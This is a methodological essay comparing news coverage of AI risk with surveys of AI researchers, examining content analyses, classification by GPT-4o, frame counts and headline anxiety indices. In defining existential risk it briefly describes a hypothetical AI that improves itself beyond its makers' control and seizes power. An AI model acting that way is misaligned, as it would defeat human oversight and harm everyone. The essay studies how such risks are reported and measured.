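# Media coverage of AI risk compared with what surveyed AI researchers believe

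## What is being compared, and what would count as a gap

News organisations report many dangers from artificial intelligence (AI), including faked videos, automated fraud, lost jobs and human extinction. Since 2016, several teams have run large surveys asking AI researchers, meaning people who publish AI research, about the same dangers. Communication scholars have counted and classified the news coverage. People who say the press misrepresents the risks of AI mostly rely on impressions, and they disagree about whether it exaggerates or understates them. Comparing the surveys with the studies of news coverage allows a test of their claim.

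### Two opposed complaints

In a Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that the public hears about two futures, one in which AI saves everyone and one in which it kills everyone, and that the second has received far more coverage since ChatGPT appeared. She grants that other framings are published, but says they attract less debate. She attributes this partly to readership, citing a Guardian writer's report that a piece on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as its best-case companion. She also objects that reporters quote warnings of extinction but rarely mention the few very rich donors who finance many of the organisations behind those warnings. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) made a similar criticism of a documentary, saying its director let such warnings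 go unchallenged.

A team at University College London made much the same complaint after asking researchers what worried them most. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) contrasted the prominence of existential risk in media and policy with their finding that only about 3% of AI researchers named it as their greatest worry. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam called the result a corrective to "media hype".

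The opposite complaint is that journalists are too kind to the technology. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen concluded from published studies that reporting on AI tends to follow the industry's lead and to take claims about what the technology can do at face value. Nielsen was then director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. A 2018 study of British news found that nearly 60% of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A later review of 30 studies, by Saba Rebecca Brause and coauthors, found mostly positive evaluations of AI. Nielsen acknowledges that killer-robot stories exist, citing Weiss-Blatt on them, but claims that they do not dominate.

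Both complaints could be true. Most of Nielsen's evidence predates the boom in generative AI, whereas Weiss-Blatt mostly describes the months after ChatGPT's release. She also focuses on the stories that get the most attention, while he considers coverage as a whole, much of it business news that is soon forgotten.

A single story can draw both complaints. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing the leading developers of gambling with people's lives, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected that coverage had hardly questioned where these claims came from and that the press had long allowed the AI industry to set the terms of debate. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made the related point that a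 technology that might end civilisation should also be able to handle office email, so a warning can both alarm people and advertise the product.

Taken as claims about a gap between news coverage and researchers' opinions, both complaints rest on measurements of only one side. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers but assumed that existential risk is prominent in the media. The studies Nielsen summarises measured news coverage but not researchers' opinions.

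### Near-term, catastrophic and existential risk

Near-term risks are harms from AI that already occur or that could occur without a large technical advance, such as when a scammer clones a relative's voice and phones to ask for money. Few people dispute that such harms exist. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence, states that general-purpose systems "are already causing real-world harm" (quoted in ASIS International, *2026 international safety report*, 2026).

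Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as a pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI's help, but sources set different thresholds for it. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave its panel of 272 experts, which included policymakers and corporate risk staff as well as researchers, a threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible loss on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which would be over 800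 million people at today's population.

The choice of threshold can matter more than any other difference. The same Forecasting Research Institute survey, from May and June 2026, also asked about a smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. For the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the median was 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. A journalist could therefore accurately report "more likely than not" or "one in a hundred" from the same survey.

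Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The usual example is an AI system that improves itself until its makers can no longer control it, then permanently takes control from them. This would be existential even if people survived. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential, provided humanity recovered. Not every study uses this definition. When O'Donovan and colleagues sorted their answers, they described existential risk as the fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm", which covers much more than extinction.

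The terms overlap because "near-term" describes how soon a harm could happen, while the other two describe its size. Suppose a criminal uses today's AI tools to shut down a hospital network and 60 patients die. That is a near-term harm and a catastrophe under California's definition, but it falls far short of one under the Forecasting Research Institute's. Anyone who sorts news articles into these categories needs a written rule for such cases before starting.

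### What content analysis and surveys can show

Content analysis means sorting texts into categories by stated rules, by hand or by computer, and counting the results. The analyst picks outlets and dates, searches for articles containing chosen words, decides whether to count headlines, paragraphs or whole articles, and writes instructions for categorizing each one. Ideally, two people apply the instructions separately to check whether they agree. The method can establish how often extinction comes up, whether that changed after a given month, and whom reporters quote.

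An analysis of media coverage cannot establish what readers took away, or whether a reported claim is true. It can also easily mislead. If the rule is to count every article that mentions extinction, a column that ridicules the idea counts the same as one that argues for it. The search terms also determine the total against which extinction stories are measured. A search for "AI" together with "risk" will return a much higher share of them than a search for "AI" alone, even in the same newspaper and week.

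A survey of researchers shows only how opinions were distributed among those who answered, given the wording of the questions and the date they were asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides unusually good evidence that wording matters. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents, chosen at random, were given probabilities and asked for the number of years; their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The rest were given years and asked for probabilities, and their answers put it 34 years away. This difference is an effect of framing, the choice of what a question or text stresses, and newspapers also frame the stories they report.

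Survey results can also be distorted by non-response bias, which arises when the people who decline to answer differ from those who respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take that survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined because he thought many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective for granted. One refusal makes no meaningful difference, but if researchers who find extinction far-fetched decline more often than others, the remaining answers will make the field look more worried than it is. The bias can also run in the other direction. Using a different questionnaire does not eliminate the problem, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection among their own respondents.

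Dates cause another problem. Most content analyses cover news up to 2024, and researchers answered the largest surveys in 2023 and 2024. Both predate the wave of extinction coverage that followed Coxon's resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) counted more than 110 million views for the resignation post alone. Comparing September 2026 headlines with autumn 2023 answers would mix up a difference between journalists and researchers with three years of change in AI.

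### Gaps in salience, likelihood and tone

"The news exaggerates the risk" can mean at least three things.

Salience is the share of attention a risk gets. In a newspaper it might be the proportion of articles about that risk, and in a survey the proportion of people who name it as their main worry. Likelihood is how probable the harm is said to be. Newspapers seldom give a probability in their own voice, so in practice this means the figures and phrases they quote. Tone is how alarmed or hopeful the text is, whatever its subject. The three can vary independently. For example, a newspaper might run many articles about a risk while quoting experts who consider it unlikely, and those articles might be alarmed or hopeful.

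An invented newspaper, the *Harbour Courier*, publishes 400 articles about AI in one year. Of these, 200 discuss some risk, including 6 that concern extinction. All 6 repeat the same expert's estimate of a 20% chance of extinction by 2100. Most of the other articles cheerfully report new products and company results. An invented researcher, Dr Osei, is asked to divide 100 points of worry among the risks of AI, and gives 3 to extinction and most of the rest to fraud and surveillance. Dr Osei puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 2%. Coders then score the 400 articles, and a short essay by Dr Osei on the future of AI, from −2 (alarmed) to +2 (hopeful).

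| Measure | *Harbour Courier* | Dr Osei | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience of extinction | 3% of risk articles | 3 of 100 points of worry | None |
| Likelihood of extinction by 2100 | 20% | 2% | *Courier* ten times higher |
| Tone about AI overall | +1 | −1 | *Courier* more hopeful by 2 points |

A critic of doom coverage would point to the 20%, a critic of boosterism would point to the +1, and both would be reading the *Courier* correctly. Someone who only counted topics would find no gap. But dividing the 6 articles by 400 instead of 200 would halve the newspaper's share and produce one.

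The most common mistake is to compare answers to different questions. University College London's finding that 3% of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry cannot refute a newspaper's report of a 10% chance of extinction, because researchers can worry more about something else without thinking extinction improbable. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided probability questions because they think such forecasts hide the uncertainty and variety of scientific opinion. That choice is defensible, but it means their result doesn't show how likely researchers think the risks they worry about are.

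Real researchers have mixed views, as Dr Osei does. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. This complicates the Reuters Institute's complaint. If most researchers are hopeful on balance, hopeful coverage may match their tone quite well but leave out the chance of extremely bad outcomes that many of them also see.

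Tone can differ even when the number is the same. Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear a 10% chance that the aircraft they were boarding would crash. If one reporter prints the figure with the aircraft comparison and another prints it with the caveat about uncertainty, a content analysis that recorded only the percentage would score their reports as identical.

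### What a gap leaves open

Even if a careful study found that the news gives extinction a higher probability than researchers do, it would not follow that the news is wrong, because researchers' answers are opinions about a future nobody has observed. Grace and colleagues say that the predictions of their own respondents, who are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting, "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". Karanam, whose team disagrees with that survey about almost everything else, also values expert views for what they reveal about current perceptions of risk and not for their predictive power. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), describes the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI as "deeply uncertain".

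A gap between how likely the press and researchers consider a risk could mean that the press is alarmist, that researchers are complacent, or that the two groups are guessing differently. Knowing what caused the gap would not show which group is right. The social amplification of risk framework, a theory of how people and institutions strengthen or weaken signals about a hazard as they pass them on, may help explain why newspapers emphasize a risk more than researchers do, but a warning that has been amplified can still be correct.

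Salience is harder still to judge because it is unclear how much attention each risk should get. Extinction deserves little coverage if coverage should follow probability alone. But if it should follow probability multiplied by harm, a 1% chance of losing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, and the *Courier*'s 6 articles a year begin to seem too few. O'Donovan and colleagues would object to this reasoning, since they want policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. Their objection has force because the result depends entirely on the 1% estimate, which nobody can check.

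## Counting which risks the news reports

Salience looks like the easiest gap to measure because the news side only requires a count, though the result depends on how the researcher defines AI news and risk. Fast and Horvitz studied 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), documented growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Most later studies examined the topics or tone of AI coverage in general. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) name three exceptions that focused on risks or negative effects: Chuan and colleagues in 2019, Ouchchy and colleagues in 2020, and Nguyen and Hekman, whose article appeared in print in 2024. All three used articles published before ChatGPT was released.

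Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos counted risks in news from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Most of that period follows the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Every step of their study loses articles or adds errors.

### From links to articles

The team chose countries with plenty of online news in English because they could check the results in that language. This choice leaves out a lot of news coverage. For example, *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) notes that González-Arias and López-García studied how newspapers in Belgium, France, Portugal and Spain construct AI risks.

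The team then compiled a list of 40 search terms. They searched the *New York Times* for "A.I." and "Artificial Intelligence", extracted the most frequent phrases from the articles they found, and picked 31 that concerned AI. They took the other nine from 2,724 articles in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The list includes "deepfake", "facial recognition" and "predictive policing", but also "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which bring in articles unrelated to AI. It omits "superintelligence", which probably excluded few articles because one on that subject would usually contain "artificial intelligence" as well.

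The team searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, for these words and found 921,057 links from 244 sites. To remove companies' press releases and sites that just collect other people's stories, they kept only outlets on an independent list of news organisations. That left 178,172 links.

The researchers lost the largest share of their remaining articles when they tried to download the text. They obtained 31,252 articles, or 17.5% of the links, because the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. The study therefore mostly describes free news, and its final set has 836 articles from Forbes and 366 from the *New York Times*. Nobody knows whether the missing four fifths had the same mix of risks. The count understates coverage of existential risk if subscription newspapers write about it more than free ones do, and overstates it if they give more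 space to other subjects, such as employment law.

### From articles to harms

Allaham and colleagues counted "negative impacts" rather than articles, because one article can mention several risks. An article about AI in hospitals, for example, might mention misdiagnosis, leaked records and layoffs. They defined negative impacts as risks or harms from an AI system that have affected people or might do so, which includes warnings of extinction as well as wrongful arrests.

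GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, did most of the reading. It first picked out the 20,935 articles that described any effect of AI, good or bad. It then summarised each negative impact in one sentence, producing 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles, about three per article. Finally, it assigned each summary to one risk category.

The authors checked the model against their own labels using the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose 10 articles in a batch mention fraud, and a model flags 12 articles, 9 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged articles that deserved the flag, is 9/12 or 0.75. Its recall, the share of fraud articles that it found, is 9/10 or 0.90. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

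F1 = (2 × 0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82

GPT-4o also scored 0.82 at deciding whether each of 300 test articles described an effect of AI. Its summaries were satisfactory for 48 of 50 articles. It scored 0.90 at sorting 300 impacts into risk categories, averaged so that rare categories count as much as common ones. Scores for individual categories ranged from 0.76 to 1.00.

Those scores are good, but the errors lean in one direction. The authors found an effect of AI in 77% of their 300 randomly chosen articles, while GPT-4o found one in only 67% of the full set. Chance in a sample of 300 might account for a difference of about five points, but this one is ten. The model probably excluded some articles that a human reader would have kept. If those articles mentioned their risks only in passing, risks that are usually mentioned that way were undercounted relative to others.

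### The seven domains

For its categories the team used the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that merged 56 published lists of AI risks at the time. It groups them into seven domains:

- Discrimination and toxicity covers biased treatment of groups and exposure to hateful or abusive content.
- Privacy and security covers leaks of personal information and attacks on AI systems.
- Misinformation covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread without anyone intending it.
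- Malicious actors and misuse covers people who use AI for propaganda, fraud, hacking, surveillance or weapons.
- Human-computer interaction covers overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency.
- Socioeconomic and environmental harm covers lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power, weak regulation, races between developers, and energy use.
- AI system safety, failures and limitations covers everything from unreliable software to AI that pursues goals of its own.

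Some of the boundaries between categories differ from what a newspaper reader would expect. A campaign's faked video of a candidate counts as misuse, even though most people would also call it misinformation, the category used when a chatbot makes up a criminal record for the candidate.

The table covers only articles that reported some negative impact. It gives the percentage of these articles in each country that reported at least one harm in a given domain. The first column pools all six countries.

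| Domain | All | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36 | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33 | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| Safety, failures and limitations | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 19 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
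| Privacy and security | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

In the United States, socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 37.3% of these articles, malicious use in 31.1%, and safety and failures in 20.0%. The US figures for all seven domains add up to about 152% because one article can report several kinds of harm. Dividing by the total number of domain mentions instead would lower the safety share from 20% to 13%. Including articles that report no harm makes a bigger difference. Across the six countries, safety problems appear in 19% of the articles that report a harm but in under 8% of all 31,252 articles about AI.

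Allaham and colleagues also compared the news with the documents MIT used to build the Repository. Misinformation ranks last of the seven risk categories in the documents, appearing in 46% of them, and fifth in the news. Misuse ranks third in the documents, at 71%, and second in the news. Allaham and colleagues infer that journalists favour tangible harms to society. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because someone who lists AI risks tries to include them all, while a reporter usually writes about one event. A risk's presence on a list also doesn't show how much the list's author worries about it, and surveys are a better source for that.

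The study is also hard to reproduce. According to its text, the model chose among the Repository's subdomains, but the prompt printed in the appendix offers 32 other categories, such as "criminal activities" and "humanness". Anyone reproducing the table from the appendix would have to guess how those 32 map onto the seven domains.

### National and political differences

American and South African outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental harm most often, while outlets in the other four countries most often reported misuse. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the high South African figure may reflect the importance of social justice there. Their statistical tests indicated that coverage of every risk domain except privacy varied between countries by more than chance would explain.

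The sample can't really support claims about nations, though. The *Daily Maverick* supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the *Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli ones. A single editor with a strong interest in labour issues could produce a "national" difference, and a test that treats each article as an independent observation wouldn't account for this. The American and British figures are more reliable because they draw on 69 and 18 sites respectively, although the *Guardian* supplied 38% of the British articles.

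The team also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets reported misuse in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets also reported discrimination and toxicity more often (36.1% compared with 24.9%), but socioeconomic and environmental harm less often (25.7% compared with 36.7%).

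Conservative outlets paid more attention to discrimination than left-leaning outlets did because of who they thought was suffering it. Their articles complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's training skewed it against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Both sets of stories fall under the same domain, so someone looking only at the domain counts would think that the right shares the left's concern and feels it more strongly.

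"Right-leaning" also has a narrow meaning here. The group contributed only about 460 of the 7,983 American articles, mostly from commentary sites such as Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business fall into a separate right-of-centre group, which reported socioeconomic and environmental harm in 40.2% of its articles, the highest share of any group. The two groups may differ because of the gap between business reporting and political commentary as much as because of ideology.

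### Finding the extinction stories

None of the figures so far is for extinction risk alone. The safety domain includes AI that pursues its own goals against human interests and AI with dangerous capabilities, but also AI that performs badly, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. A story about a chatbot that fails at arithmetic and a story about AI exterminating humanity therefore count equally toward the total. When Allaham and colleagues read examples, they found that safety stories in left-leaning outlets focused on weak guardrails and unreliable chatbots, while those in right-leaning outlets focused on catastrophe and loss of control. They gave no figures for this difference.

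So the American 20.0% is not the share of coverage about extinction. That share could be higher, because warnings about extinction can also be counted under other domains. A warning that terrorists will design a pandemic with AI belongs under misuse, and a warning that reckless competition between laboratories will end in disaster may well go under socioeconomic harm.

The same team's wider study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), does count existential risk separately. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos applied nearly the same procedure to English-language news from 27 countries over the same months. They started from a list of risks that other researchers had compiled from government and company policies, then added 16 categories, including existential risk, for harms that appeared in the news but not on the list. Two of them labelled 1,060 impacts separately, and their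 agreement scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Of the 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9% mentioned risks to legal rights, 7.24% mentioned an existential risk, and only 1.86% mentioned environmental risk. The articles that mentioned an existential risk made up less than 3% of all 42,853 articles the team downloaded. The categories of the two studies don't match exactly, but the low environmental figure strongly suggests that the large "socioeconomic and environmental" share in the six-country study is almost entirely socioeconomic.

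The 7.24% figure for existential risk may be too high. GPT-4o did much worse with this longer list of categories, averaging an F1 of 0.60, and the reported results cover only the six groups of risks it could find fairly reliably. Existential risk was among the best, with a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.84. Human coders found 38 existential impacts in the test sample. Given those scores, the model flagged about 48, including 36 of the 38, so it counted too many. If it made mistakes at the same rate throughout, the true share would be nearer 5.7%.

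GPT-4o also missed nearly all the statements that described no harm. The human coders found 97 of these among the 1,060 supposed impacts, and GPT-4o identified about 5 of them. It spread the rest across the actual risk categories, which inflated their counts.

The printed prompt defines "existential threats" in terms of unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency, nearly repeating the definition of a neighbouring category. This is harmless if it is a printing mistake. If GPT-4o received that definition, its high recall suggests that it classified by the category's name instead, and the figure then depends on how the model interpreted "existential".

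Even with generous allowance for all this, existential risk was a minor subject in freely available English-language news up to October 2024. Allaham and colleagues call it "a small but not entirely insignificant part" of the reporting. That counts against the idea that doom dominated the news. It does little to refute Weiss-Blatt's narrower complaint about which stories attract the most attention, because each article counts once regardless of how many people read it.

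The six-country study offered only examples of a political difference, but these figures show a modest one. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. By region, the share was 9.0% in Europe and 6.7% in North America. The 23.1% figure for right-leaning outlets in Oceania is easy to misuse because, according to the paper, such outlets are barely present in that part of the sample. Just 3 articles out of 13 would give that percentage.

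### Counts of 2025 and 2026 coverage

Academic counts of news stories lag behind the coverage they measure. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) analyses 208 articles from the year before generative AI took off. The study behind the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* covers news only up to September 2023.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) covers the paywalled *Wall Street Journal* through December 2025. Shen kept every article that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 risk words, such as "danger", "fear" or "crisis". The share of the newspaper's articles that met both criteria rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, climbing particularly steeply after 2022.

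Much of that rise must be real, but the level is too high, because an article counts even if it mentions a bank's chatbot in one paragraph and fear of a recession in another. Shen had a computer group the 7,787 articles into 18 topics by their vocabulary and then examined the 20 most typical articles in each. In four topics, at most three of the 20 were about harm from AI, and in one of those, none were. Shen dropped these four but kept any topic with at least five relevant articles out of 20, so three-quarters of the articles in a remaining topic could still be irrelevant.

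Shen then matched the surviving topics to a newer edition of the MIT Repository, which draws on 74 lists and contains 1,725 risks. The safety domain received a weight of zero, even though the *Journal* had published stories about safety risks. One of Shen's examples of a clear AI-risk headline is "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". The method compares the vocabulary of broad topics with the wording of definitions, so it misses any risk that does not form a topic of its own. The "misinformation" series peaked mainly with news of regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders. That may suit Shen's purpose, which was to find out whether share prices respond to AI news, but it makes the series a poor measure of how much the newspaper wrote about misinformation.

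The best available figures for 2026 come from CARMA, a commercial media-monitoring company that analyzed 6,006 articles from 45 markets, published between January and June. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports that 67% of the mentions of opportunities or risks were of opportunities, down from 72% in 2025. Some of that drop may come from a change in the sample, since the 2025 analysis covered 37 markets, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*.

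Among the risks, job losses received 20% of the coverage, misinformation 19%, cybercrime 18% and privacy 15%. AI operating "beyond meaningful human oversight" received 13%, and AI that makes it easier to create biological or other dangerous materials received 1%. The shares across all categories add up to roughly 100%, whereas Allaham and colleagues' categories overlap, so comparing the two can't show whether coverage of any risk has risen or fallen. Extinction again has no category of its own. The missing oversight category would presumably include a takeover by machines, but also a bank letting software refuse loans unsupervised. Sanchis tracked a narrative of AI as an existential threat month by month but gives no figure for it, and it was not among the four leading narratives of the half-year.

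That sample ends in June 2026, before Coxon's resignation made the odds of human extinction what Axios called "a gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of other people.

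## Measuring alarm in the news before and after ChatGPT

Counting topics does not distinguish a calm article about AI fraud from a panicked one, so researchers who want to know whether coverage became more alarmed also need to measure tone. They have mostly used four measures: sentiment scores, hand-coding, frame semantics and an "anxiety index". All four are also affected by things other than alarm, which explains much of the disagreement between their studies.

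### What each measure mistakes for alarm

Sentiment scoring takes the least effort of the methods. Older programs count words from fixed lists of positive and negative terms, while newer ones have a language model label a text positive, neutral or negative. Both can score a text as negative about AI when only its subject is grim. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) cite an *El País* headline about using artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women. The headline mentions cancer and poverty, but it probably reports good news.

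Human coders would rarely misread that headline, but they have trouble with broad categories. If the instructions ask whether an article stresses AI's benefits or its costs, coders will put a column by someone who thinks chatbots are useless and a column by someone who thinks they will seize power under "costs", though only the second writer is alarmed.

Frame semantics analyzes text one sentence at a time. A semantic frame is a standard description of a type of situation, such as a theft or a warning, and the roles that people and things play in it. The term is narrower than "framing" in the usual sense of choosing what to stress. A program labels the situations in each sentence and researchers count the dangerous ones, so a sentence that ridicules a warning still counts as a warning.

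The anxiety index adds up headline features, such as question marks, the future tense and verbs that cast AI as the one acting. Editors use several of these simply to attract clicks.

Only a human coder would be likely to call the invented headline "Experts dismiss warning that AI will destroy humanity" reassuring. A word list would detect "dismiss", "warning" and "destroy", and a frame program would detect a warning and an act of destruction. The index would detect AI as the actor, the future tense and a frightening subject.

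### Danger and warning on 18 news sites

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, applied frame semantics to news that the general public reads. They took a ranking of the most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription. That left 18 sites (eight American, five British and five Indian), including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. They used Google Search to collect articles from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. After removing duplicates and pages whose text never mentioned AI, they had 5,846 articles containing 49,120 sentences about AI.

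The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. Google may also be more likely to return recent pages, which would exaggerate the rise.

The team found the frames with LOME, a program trained on FrameNet, a database of frames. LOME looks for a word that evokes a frame, then for the phrases that fill its roles. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" evokes the Warning frame, "artists" fills the role of speaker, and the rest of the sentence is the topic. The program found 420,155 instances of frames. From the frames that occurred at least 100 times, the researchers picked 19 that concern danger, after reading samples of each.

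The table, worked out from their counts, shows how many of every 10,000 frames were danger frames.

| Frame | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Risky situation | 23.7 | 44.3 |
| Being at risk | 22.5 | 31.1 |
| Predicament (mostly the word "problem") | 20.0 | 12.2 |
| The other 15 danger frames | 102.1 | 109.1 |
| All 19 | 175.8 | 219.5 |

Danger frames grew by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, while the Warning frame tripled. Almost all the growth came from warnings and general talk of risk. The other 15 danger frames, which include killing, weapons, attacks and catastrophe, hardly changed as a group. Catastrophe fell slightly, from 13.3 to 11.9, though that could be chance.

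Ryazanov and colleagues interpret the growth in warnings as a shift towards caution "and perhaps even alarmism". But a warning in the news usually comes from somebody the reporter is quoting. If more people issued warnings in early 2023, the count would rise even if newspapers reported them accurately and calmly, so we can't tell from the count whether the press itself became more alarmed.

Two coders also read 400 of the sentences that contained danger frames, half from before the launch and half from after, and noted whether AI was the source of the danger. One coder found that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other coder's figures were 31% and 67.5%. In many of the remaining sentences, AI was helping against a danger, such as by catching criminals or spotting disease. If these proportions hold for all the danger frames, the share in which AI itself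 was the danger grew about two and a half times, much more than the raw count suggests.

The new sentences were mostly about specific abuses such as fraud and exam cheating. Vague threats, with no explanation in the article of what AI might do, also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. The share of AI articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that features in most extinction scenarios, stayed at about 1.9%, but AI coverage grew so much that people who read the whole news were more likely to come across the idea than before.

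Two of the comparisons are less reliable. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, but the later articles also mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average compared with 8.8. More sentences about AI give the program more chances to find a danger frame, so some of the rise would have happened without any change in tone. The pooled figures also compare different mixes of sites, because only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months and coverage on the Indian sites grew roughly tenfold.

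### Anxious headlines in Europe, Britain and America

Sanguinetti and Palomo studied the same twelve months but read only headlines. They chose one national and one regional newspaper from each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, France and Germany) and found 1,682 headlines about AI, 273 before ChatGPT's launch and 1,409 after it.

Their index combines nine features of each headline. Software identified whether AI was the grammatical subject, and the researchers sorted its verbs into human and non-human actions. They counted pronouns, questions and marks of uncertainty, and treated a lack of named people and places as a sign of anxiety. They used GPT-4o to classify whether the headline presented AI as dehumanising, uncontrollable, a replacement for people, or a tool for harm. They then used principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into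 a few combinations that capture most of the variation. They added up three of these combinations and rescaled the total to a range of 0 to 10.

Average anxiety in the coverage rose by 10.59% after ChatGPT's launch. It fell by 6.82% in the national newspapers but rose by 61.41% in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional papers rushed to cover a subject they had neglected and lacked the expertise to cover it soberly.

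That may be right, but the regional figure has another likely cause. *La Voz de Galicia*, the calmest of the ten newspapers, published 79 of the headlines from before the launch. The study's growth rates imply that its share of the regional headlines then fell from about three-quarters to about a third. The regional average could therefore have risen sharply even if no newspaper had changed its tone. Several did become more anxious, but the increases given for *La Voz* and three other regional papers range from 16% to 59%, all below the figure for the group.

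The index is also not very reliable. Its features score 0.587 on McDonald's omega, which measures how closely they vary together, even after the researchers dropped five features to raise the score. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 before they treat a set of features as measuring one thing.

More seriously, the index can't be used to test whether the press exaggerates the danger of AI compared with researchers' opinions. Sanguinetti and Palomo define AI anxiety as a mistaken picture of AI as an alien force beyond human control, and their example of the mistake is a warning by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that AI might destroy civilisation. A headline that accurately reports an AI researcher's fear of extinction would therefore count as a distortion. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), who searched nearly 70,000 headlines for fear-inducing language, also assume from the start that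 public fear of AI is disproportionate.

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, used no index. They read 671 headlines from British news outlets, published between January and May 2023, and grouped them by theme:

| Theme | Share of headlines |
|---|---|
| Impending danger | 37% |
| Explanation | 26% |
| Positive capabilities | 13% |
| Negative capabilities | 11% |
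| Experiments, humour and unclassified | 13% |

"Impending danger" is a broad category that includes both a headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" and one from the *Daily Mail* saying that AI will put a quarter of jobs at risk. "Negative capabilities" covers things that had already gone wrong, such as the wrong answer from Google's chatbot that sent the company's shares down. The 37% therefore covers serious worries of every kind, and citing it as the share of headlines about extinction would be misleading.

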